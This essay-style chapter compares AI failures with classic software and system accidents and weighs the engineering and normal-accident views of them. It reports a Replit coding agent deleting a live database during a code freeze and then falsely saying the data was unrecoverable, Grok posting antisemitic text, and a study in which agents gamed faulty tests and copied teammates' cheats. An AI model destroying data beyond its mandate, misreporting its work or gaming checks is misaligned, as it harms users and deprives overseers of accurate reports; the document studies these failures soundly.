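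Engineers deliberately left the conversion unprotected. They had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three alone because the computer had a workload limit of 80%, and because they believed that those variables were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. That belief was correct for Ariane 4, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used flight path data to check it. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

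The missing flight path also explains why the supplier's tests did not find the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification, which did not call for a test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data. Such a test would have exposed the problem. The partners could also have caught it in their simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model of the unit instead of the real one.

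After the accident the inquiry Board reproduced the failure in simulation, and its first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off. The cause was therefore easy to find and repair, but it is harder to choose which part to call the bug. Candidates include the unprotected conversion, the useless alignment function, the rule for shutting down the processor and the specification. The Board listed the conversion among the primary technical causes but thought that the decision to stop the processor had "finally proved fatal". The Board blamed "specification and design errors" in its summary and described the supplier as "only following the specification".

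### Code that did what it was told

Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that Ariane 5 is typical of software accidents. In 1993 she and Turner wrote that the Therac-25 was unusual because it involved coding errors. They thought most computer-related accidents came from flawed requirements, the statements of what a system must do. Usually the requirements left something out or mishandled some state of the system or its surroundings. If that is right, more careful programming will not prevent most accidents, and neither will tests that only compare a program with its requirements.

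In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined Ariane 5 and four spacecraft missions that failed or nearly failed in 1998 and 1999. She found that in most cases the components worked as specified and the disaster came from their combined behaviour. One of the missions, NASA's Mars Polar Lander, had sensors in its legs to detect the ground, and its engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing so that it would not tip over. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements omitted this signal, so the software's designers did not allow for it. In the most likely reconstruction, the program treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

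The evidence for Leveson's claim is mixed. Mars Polar Lander had a general requirement to guard against premature landing signals, so one could equally say that the software failed to meet it. Two of the other losses look like simple slips. A file for the Mars Climate Orbiter used English units instead of metric ones, and an engineer on a Titan rocket launch entered a wrong constant. How many accidents come from requirements depends a good deal on where the investigator draws the line between a requirement and the code that implements it. The recent CrowdStrike outage also shows that a coding mistake can do immense damage by itself.

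Leveson's stronger argument is that the slip is often the least useful thing to know. On the launch pad, the Titan software showed that the rocket was not rotating, although it should have registered the Earth's rotation. Nobody was assigned to monitor that reading, and there was no formal process for checking the constants, so another wrong constant would have got through just as easily. The Therac-25 also supports this argument well. Leveson and Turner write that "there will always be another bug," and the machine remained dangerous even as AECL repaired one flaw after another.

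People disagreed about what counts as an "ordinary bug" long before modern AI. Calling an AI failure ordinary could mean that someone made a mistake in the code, as at CrowdStrike, or that the code did what someone had wrongly asked for, as on Ariane 5. The Tetris program that paused the game forever belongs with Ariane 5, because its score was in effect a specification, and the program met it. But the Ariane engineers knew the flight path and could have added it to the specification, while the developers of a trained model often cannot write down what is missing.

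### Ding on how armed forces buy software

If the worst mistakes come before the coding, it makes sense to look at how organisations decide what they want. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) does this for military software. He argues that research on military accidents concentrates on what happens after a system enters service. One school, which follows Perrow, regards accidents as unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Another holds that disciplined organisations can operate dangerous technology safely. Both tend to overlook the contractors who wrote the software and the officials who bought it.

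The Pentagon has usually bought software using the waterfall model. Officials fix the requirements first, and the contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. The people who will operate it mostly see it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways: the controls are confusing, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and known problems remain because it is too late to redesign anything. Ding also cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage.

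In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s. He told Ding that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the company in a single meeting of a few hours. Because the software worked as specified, the official inquiry could blame the crew.

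A rival explanation is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number, so crew members who asked about the old one got data on an American aircraft that was landing. That would be the kind of freak interaction that Perrow's followers expect. Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen the risk and added an alert.

Ding finds similar problems in the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 and in the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker. The collision killed ten sailors. The McCain's crew steered by touch screen and lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The Navy surveyed its crews about the system only after the collision and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

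For contrast, Ding describes the planning software that the US Air Force used in the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force's own programmers had developed it in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded it, they made several repairs within 12 hours. This is one mission, as Ding concedes, and a mistake in a flight schedule is hardly comparable to misidentifying an airliner. The study also includes no waterfall system with a good safety record. It makes a convincing case that the buying process contributed to these accidents, but offers much less evidence that another process would have prevented them.

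Ding also uses Dhahran as an illustration, and blames the failure on a disconnect between the Army's users and the Patriot's contractor, Raytheon. GAO's account only partly supports this. It documents a misunderstanding between the Army's project office and the Army's own crews, and the office released a correction five days after the Israeli data arrived. The useful information came from people running the system in a new kind of war. Earlier advice from users might not have helped, because the crews of the 1970s would presumably have said that they moved every few hours.

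Leveson would reject part of Ding's remedy. Ding recommends "agile" development, in which programmers build a system in small steps and revise it as users respond. In a report posted by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), Leveson attacks agile methods that begin the design before anyone has specified the requirements, and cites the Space Shuttle's flight software, which had very few errors, as proof that software doesn't have to be unreliable. But both think the decisive mistakes happen before the coding, and Ding accepts that a method without written requirements may not suit nuclear command and control. Ding expects AI to bring new risks to the armed forces, but adds that they will still buy it as software, often from the same contractors and under the same rules.

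## The view that AI failures are ordinary engineering failures

Ding expects armed forces to keep buying AI as software, and if they do, they might reasonably expect it to fail as software does. The view that AI failures are ordinary engineering failures extends this expectation to everyone who uses AI. Its defenders can accept that a trained model will sometimes produce a false answer or a destructive command, and still argue that serious harm usually requires a second mistake of a kind engineers have dealt with for decades, such as installing the wrong version, giving the system access it did not need, failing to monitor it or rushing for commercial reasons.

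### Limiting what a system can affect

The fullest argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (which has no connection with Knight Capital). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They mean the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

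Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A very capable system can do little damage if nobody has given it the means to act. Developers can try to train a capable system not to act against people's interests, which is called alignment, or they can limit what it can affect. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on limits.

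Narayanan and Kapoor think that two popular forms of control have only a small role. Alignment by itself leaves every safety decision to the AI while it is running. At the opposite extreme, having a person approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. Between the two, they list many techniques from older fields. These include circuit breakers like those on stock markets, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and designs that make actions reversible. Others are the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program access only to what its task requires, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. They consider the techniques from cybersecurity and verification "equally applicable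 to AI".

Least privilege carries over easily to AI. If an account has read-only access to a database, the database will reject a delete request from that account, whether it came from a careless employee, a broken script or a trained model. Formal verification carries over less completely. Narayanan and Kapoor mention using it to check code that an AI has written, which is valuable but doesn't prove anything about the model. A proof also needs a specification, which a trained model often lacks. Even for ordinary code, a proof is only as good as the specification, and the one for Ariane 5's guidance unit left out the flight path.

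Some of the essay's examples are failures that better testing could have caught. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, had a model for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the model was using information from after the moment of prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such errors are hard to find in a complex model with many inputs. They also cite Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to continue beyond a handful of turns, which explains why Microsoft missed the problem but not why the chatbot behaved as it did.

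Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that the market can reward safety comes from self-driving cars. Of four companies, Waymo had the strongest safety culture and the most commercial success, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause Waymo's success, though four companies is a small sample. They offer social media as a case where the market did not reward safety, partly because people could not easily trace harms to a particular product. They want regulation in such cases.

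Their argument also depends on an assumption about capability. They write that control is much more tractable if AI systems do not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. A limit on permissions protects a database only while the system cannot get around it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted online, rejects the idea that people can control AI as a tool without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. The incidents below are a fairer test of the claim about accidents, because none involved a system too capable for ordinary controls.

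### Vardhan's two factors

*Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) makes a similar argument from the point of view of someone who runs large computer systems. When an AI product misbehaves, its owners tend to retrain or replace the model, because they have good measurements of models and poor ones of everything else. Vardhan thinks the cause usually lies in one of four other places. The data may be stale or in a changed format. The control software may send requests to the wrong version of a model. The infrastructure may be overloaded. The operators may be unable to see a problem or undo a change safely, and may have stopped paying attention to alerts because there are so many. Knight's 97 unread e-mails would fit well in the last group.

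Vardhan sums this up in a formula:

AI reliability = model quality × system integrity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a good answer 99% of the time and the system around it works 80% of the time. The product then works about 79% of the time. A perfect model would raise that only to 80%, while improving the system to 90% would raise it to 89%. With these numbers, engineers should work on the system.

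Vardhan claims that most real failures begin outside the model and refers to "post-incident analyses across the industry", but cites none and gives no count. Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they are independent and that every failure can be assigned to either the model or its surroundings. The four groups omit permissions, so they are better suited to a system that makes predictions than to an agent that can delete things.

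### Anthropic: the missing best word

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic blamed three bugs in the software and machines that run the models (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

The first was a routing mistake. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so someone whose first message went to the wrong server would probably stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted while using the coding agent.

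The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers.

The third was the most obscure. Once a language model has calculated the probabilities for the next word, ordinary code picks the word. To avoid absurd choices, this code keeps only the most probable words, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.99. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. Because of a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, this method sometimes lost the most probable word of all. An invented example, for a sentence that begins "The sky is", illustrates the effect:

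| Next word | Model's probability | Chance of selection, normally | Chance if the code loses "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.90 | 91% | – |
| clear | 0.06 | 6% | 60% |
| grey | 0.03 | 3% | 30% |
| falling | 0.01 | 0% | 10% |

The model's calculation is the same in both cases. The code around it produces the bad sentence.

This third bug has a history much like that of Knight's counter. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that words sometimes went missing and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding the compiler fault, which now affected live answers. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

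Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the wrong setting and added a test for unexpected characters. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly slower. The explanations of the second and third bugs account for the bad behaviour itself as well as the circumstances in which it arose. If the code has dropped the best word, for example, a strange answer is predictable. The explanation of the routing bug is less complete, because Anthropic did not say why the long-input servers gave worse answers. Anthropic also could not reproduce the third bug in Sonnet 4, and reversed the August change there only as a precaution.

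Anthropic needed weeks to find the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores on standard evaluations hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn said the most interesting part was "the apparent absence of unit tests". Unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, are a very conventional precaution.

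### Replit: one database for everything

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from Replit. By SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which bars all changes, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be recovered, but he recovered it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demo, but the data was real.

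Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to the version of the post that NDTV reproduced. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, so the agent needed no special access to destroy live records. Within days, Replit began to separate the databases automatically. It also improved its tools for restoring data and, as Fortune (2025) reported, announced a planning mode in which a user can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any.

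Replit has kept the two databases separate. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Deletions can still reach the production database indirectly. If a user and the agent delete a table from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the production database when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The final safeguard therefore depends on the user reading the warning before approving the change, and Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise that approval as a possible rubber stamp.

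Masad's explanation covers how the deletion could reach live data, but not why the agent issued a destructive command during a freeze or why it then made a false statement about recovery. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, but this describes the behavior in human terms and is not a finding. SaaStr also points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which Replit has since provided. The missing documentation can explain why the agent had no correct answer, but it hardly explains the definite claim that it had "destroyed all database versions". SaaStr also doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

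The incident also counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for optimism. They argue that a system has to prove itself reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Lemkin's agent could delete a live database after nine days, apparently because nobody had thought about it. Replit's response fits their account better, since they also predict that bad behaviour will lead to a quick redesign. But the redesign protected only Replit's customers. Nine months later, a different agent deleted PocketOS's live database through access provided by another company's product.

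### Grok: deprecated code in plain English

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it that day. In a later apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and introduced "deprecated code".

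Programmers call code deprecated when they have retired it but not necessarily deleted it. By this description, the accident resembles Knight's, in which a new release reactivated an old function, but the "deprecated instructions" mentioned in the same statement were English sentences that the software added to the text Grok received with each request. xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In xAI's view, these passages made Grok put engagement before its "core values" and repeat hateful opinions already in a thread.

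xAI removed the old instructions, reorganised the surrounding software and published the new instructions. It had found a trigger, and the evidence for that trigger is fairly good, assuming that the engineers reported their experiments accurately.

The explanation of Grok's behaviour is much weaker. Knight's old function contained all the harmful behaviour, so a programmer who read it alongside the broken counter could have predicted that it would keep buying. Someone who read Grok's three old lines might have predicted that it would be rude or echo unpleasant users, but not that it would praise Hitler. The rest had to come from the model's training, the posts it was reading or its other instructions. One experiment would be to give another company's model the same three lines and the same threads to read. If its replies were civil, the lines could not be the whole cause.

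There are more specific reasons for doubt. Engadget reported that some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, which does not fit well with a bot that merely echoes a thread. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so instructions of this kind were not only a leftover. Czopek concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it collects probably all contributed.

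Musk said something similar on 12 July, at about the time of the apology, when he complained that it was surprisingly hard to keep Grok away from both left-wing views and "mechahitler". According to Maginative's copy of the post, he had spent several hours on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the trained model underneath the product. If he was right, deleting three lines removed the trigger but not the model's underlying tendency.

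### Who benefits from a bug

Critics of the engineering view can argue from the Grok case that a mistake in conventional code may expose a tendency in the model that the code did not create. Fixing the code would then leave the tendency in place for another mistake to expose. Critics can add that companies have a motive to attribute a failure to the code alone. A bug is specific, sounds temporary and can be announced as fixed, while a flaw in the model casts doubt on everything the company sells.

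xAI had this motive in a strong form, because it was releasing its next model, Grok 4, in the same week. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI called the episode an isolated incident and blamed the system prompt instead of the underlying model. "Isolated" is hard to accept. In the preceding months Grok had also posted repeatedly about "white genocide" and expressed doubt about the death toll of the Holocaust, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The same report quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". Grok's own account later described "MechaHitler" as a "bug-induced nightmare", though a chatbot's remarks about itself are not evidence of anything much.

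Anthropic also had an interest in attributing the problem to a bug, because some users suspected it of deliberately giving them worse answers to save money. That interest does not make the explanation false. Anthropic described how the compiler fault worked and published code that demonstrates it, so that outside engineers could check the claim. xAI's statement gave the conclusions of its experiments but not the results.

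Motive also affects which failures companies choose to write up. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. A failure is easier to write up when the engineers have found a definite cause and removed it. Conventional bugs will therefore make up a larger share of published postmortems than of AI failures in general. Vardhan's claim about the majority of failures rests on such postmortems.

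A later case from Anthropic shows that AI failures and ordinary engineering failures can be hard to tell apart even when nobody is hiding anything. Users complained about Claude Code for several weeks in March and April 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes. One was a deliberate decision to have the model reason less by default. Another was a bug. Anthropic meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but the program deleted it again at every later turn. As a result, the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product, so Hearn's complaint about missing tests would not have applied.

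The remaining change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and usually 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing revealed no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one by one. One test showed that this line reduced performance by 3%, so the company deleted it. One can guess why a word limit might make a model worse at programming, but Anthropic did not need to know the reason to fix the problem. The postmortem gives the lost notes and the word limit the same status, although it explains how the damage happened only for the lost notes.

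### Causes within reach

Defenders of the engineering view can reasonably reply that every accident has several causes, and that engineers should act on the ones they can control. Any one of three repairs would have prevented Knight's loss. Similarly, Replit did not need to know why its agent issued the command to prevent the deletion, because an agent without access to live data cannot delete it. Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument to deception, in which a system appears to behave well until it has enough power to misbehave. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect much of the protection to come from defences outside the model.

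Richard Cook's remark about gravity and air accidents fits this reply, since engineers cannot remove gravity and so work on the aircraft instead. But a model's tendencies are harder to design around than gravity, whose strength is known and the same on every flight. Those tendencies can change with a new version or a new line in the model's instructions, and xAI and Anthropic both learned what certain lines did only after the public had seen the results.

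How well the reply works also depends on the kind of harm. Deleting a database is a distinct action that permissions can block. Grok caused harm by posting text, which was the job xAI had given it. Permissions can't distinguish an acceptable post from an antisemitic one, so xAI could either switch the bot off, as it did after 16 hours, or rely on something that judges content, such as the model's own training or a filter, which is often another trained model.

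In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the reply also supports only the view's prescription, not its description. Working on the causes within reach would be sensible even if AI failures were unlike any failures before them, just as a hospital isolates patients with a disease that nobody yet understands. Anthropic's bugs of 2025 fit the description well. Replit's accident fits it only in the part that concerns the database, and the conventional explanation of Grok's failure goes no further than three sentences of English.

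## The view that AI failures emerge from complex systems

In postmortems like Anthropic's, engineers look for a faulty part and repair it. Perrow argued that this is not enough in some systems, because several small failures, each easy to handle by itself, can combine in a way nobody foresaw. He developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and several researchers have since applied it to AI.

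### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures and operators can all fail, so designers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot observe directly. Two small failures can then combine to defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it.

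Perrow's theory requires a system to be complex and to have little slack. A university is complex, but it has slack because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam has almost no slack, but when it breaks, the reason is usually easy to understand.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |
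| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Scharre's CNAS report describes the Three Mile Island accident. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their line, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have revealed it. As the reactor overheated, it shut itself down and a relief valve opened to reduce pressure. That valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Meanwhile, they followed their training and cut back the emergency water, which made things worse.

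Perrow calls such an event a system accident or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, and such accidents may still be very rare. The word "inevitable" depends on how long people run the system and how many copies they run. If the chance of an accident is p in each year of operation, and the years are independent, then over n years:

chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

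A plant with a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident each year has about a 3% chance of an accident in 30 years. A hundred such plants have about a 95% chance of at least one accident over the same period.

Perrow applies the term "system accident" strictly. He thinks most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are component failures that people could have prevented. In the purest kind of system accident, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. He excludes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because all three involved large, avoidable mistakes.

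### From nuclear plants to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Trained models are opaque, so operators may not recognise a near miss. Networked systems also act faster than people can intervene, and competition rewards speed over caution. Extra safeguards can backfire, because a monitor is one more part that can fail unnoticed, and people who trust it may take greater risks. Perrow had already made a similar point in *Normal Accidents*, noting that tests of a new safety system at Chernobyl helped produce the meltdown. Maas makes an exception for decisions that a slow human organisation carries out, such as criminal sentences, because its staff have time to notice errors.

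Maas treats opacity as a form of complexity, which stretches Perrow's theory because Perrow was mainly concerned with hidden connections between parts. An opaque model that sorts e-mail can make baffling mistakes when nothing else has failed, and those mistakes need not spread.

Five years later, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) disagreed with Maas about coupling. They placed the AI of the time in the same part of Perrow's chart as universities, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten as companies linked models to cars, credit cards and other services, and suggested confirmation screens to restore some slack. They also added two risk factors. The first is availability, because almost anyone can get hold of a model, whereas few can build a reactor. The second is incompleteness,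 because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar data.

Their forecast about coupling has held up well. At PocketOS, one request from an agent deleted a live database within seconds. Their examples of accidents are less convincing. In one, a translation system rendered "good morning" as "attack them" and the police arrested an innocent man. Somebody believed a bad output, and there is no sign of an unforeseen interaction. They also write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow does not count it as a system accident.

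In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude from the theory that engineers should examine how an AI component changes the system around it before anything goes wrong, instead of searching for a root cause afterwards. They also warn that instruments can mislead, as at Three Mile Island, where two contradictory pressure gauges added to the confusion. In their view, an AI that reports only that something has failed is easier to fix than one that gives a false explanation. Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information like this when it told him that his data could not be recovered.

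### Was Knight a normal accident?

Knight's router was tightly coupled to the market. The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The error also affected other investors who traded the same shares that morning, giving them better or worse prices than they would have got otherwise.

The accident had some interactive complexity too. In 2005 Knight broke Power Peg while adapting its counter for another application, and in 2012 the attempt to undo the update spread the problem to seven more servers. Perrow had hidden connections like these in mind, and they make it reasonable for McCallum to describe the accident as harmless events that happened to combine.

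Even so, it is doubtful that Knight was a normal accident. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted it. That finding alone doesn't settle the question, since a second look at the closed valve might also have changed the outcome at Three Mile Island. But Perrow, as Scharre quotes him, looks for multiple failures that are "not in a direct operational sequence". Knight's failures were in direct sequence, since the flag started the old function, which then ran without a working counter while handling the same order. Knight had also made a serious and avoidable mistake by leaving its router without the controls that the market access rule required. The accident is better described as a component failure in a tightly coupled system. The coupling explains why the loss was so large, but it did not make the loss unavoidable.

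### The flash crash of 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a better example of a normal accident, because programs belonging to different firms produced it together. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators concluded that it began when a trader tried to hedge an existing holding by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), put their value at over $4 billion. The trader used an algorithm that set its pace by a simple rule:

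contracts to sell this minute = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule did not depend on price. It made sense if heavy trading meant there were plenty of willing buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, trading rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000. The algorithm then increases its sales from 1,800 a minute to 9,000, even if most of the extra trading comes from firms reselling contracts they have just bought.

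The regulators' report on that afternoon, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describes a similar "hot potato" effect, in which high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at very high speed, rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the futures lost about 3%, and so did a fund that tracks the same index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which suggests that their programs were working as usual.

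A check like the one Knight omitted would probably have found nothing wrong at any of these firms. Testing one program alone would also have revealed little, because the danger came from how the other programs would respond to it. But people's choices still mattered, since, as Scharre points out, the seller could have programmed the algorithm to take account of price and time.

The cause of the crash is also disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement said the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. This later evidence is compatible with Chilton's 2010 conclusion that there was "no one culprit".

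### Two Patriot shootdowns

Scharre also applies the theory to two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. On 24 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have corrected the mistake, but it failed. The operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

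The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in an automatic firing mode, so this amounted to an order to fire. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators never established why it struck that aircraft.

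The April shootdown fits Perrow's theory well, because a false signal, a new precaution and a confusing control combined in a way the operator did not expect. The March shootdown fits it less well. The identification system had performed badly in many training exercises and nobody had fixed it, which is closer to Ding's account of known problems that persist while a system is in use.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 batteries were in the field, so a battery might have made such a mistake on millions of occasions. As in the formula for plants, a tiny chance of error on each occasion was enough to make an accident likely.

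### Three meanings of "emergent"

People often call behaviour like the flash crash emergent, meaning that nobody specified it. The word has at least three meanings in discussions of AI, which require different kinds of investigation.

Behaviour can emerge from interacting parts, as it did in the 2010 flash crash. Each part follows rules that its owner knows, and an investigator with complete records could in principle replay the interaction. Engineers in system safety, the field associated with Leveson, regard safety as emergent in this way because it depends on how equipment, operators and organisations work together. They try to design controls for the whole system, whereas Perrow doubts that controls will always be enough. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons for AI from system safety.

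Behaviour can also emerge from training, even in a system with only one component. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of image classifiers that mislabel a picture after someone changes a single pixel. They cite research that traces such errors to patterns that people cannot see but that help to classify images correctly. The classifier learned to use these patterns without being told to. Perrow's theory explains little about such errors, or about misalignment learned in training, because they may not involve any interaction between components.

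Finally, behaviour can emerge among many agents, when a model does things in a group that it seldom does alone.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this last possibility in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and registered the designs and predictions in advance. An agent is one session of a model that submits work, counted again in each round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

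Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several of these experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
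| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and the results support both. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, since changing it changes how many of them copy the cheat. The record also shows them working code, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after the system had rejected it.

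The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from the honest agents held it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

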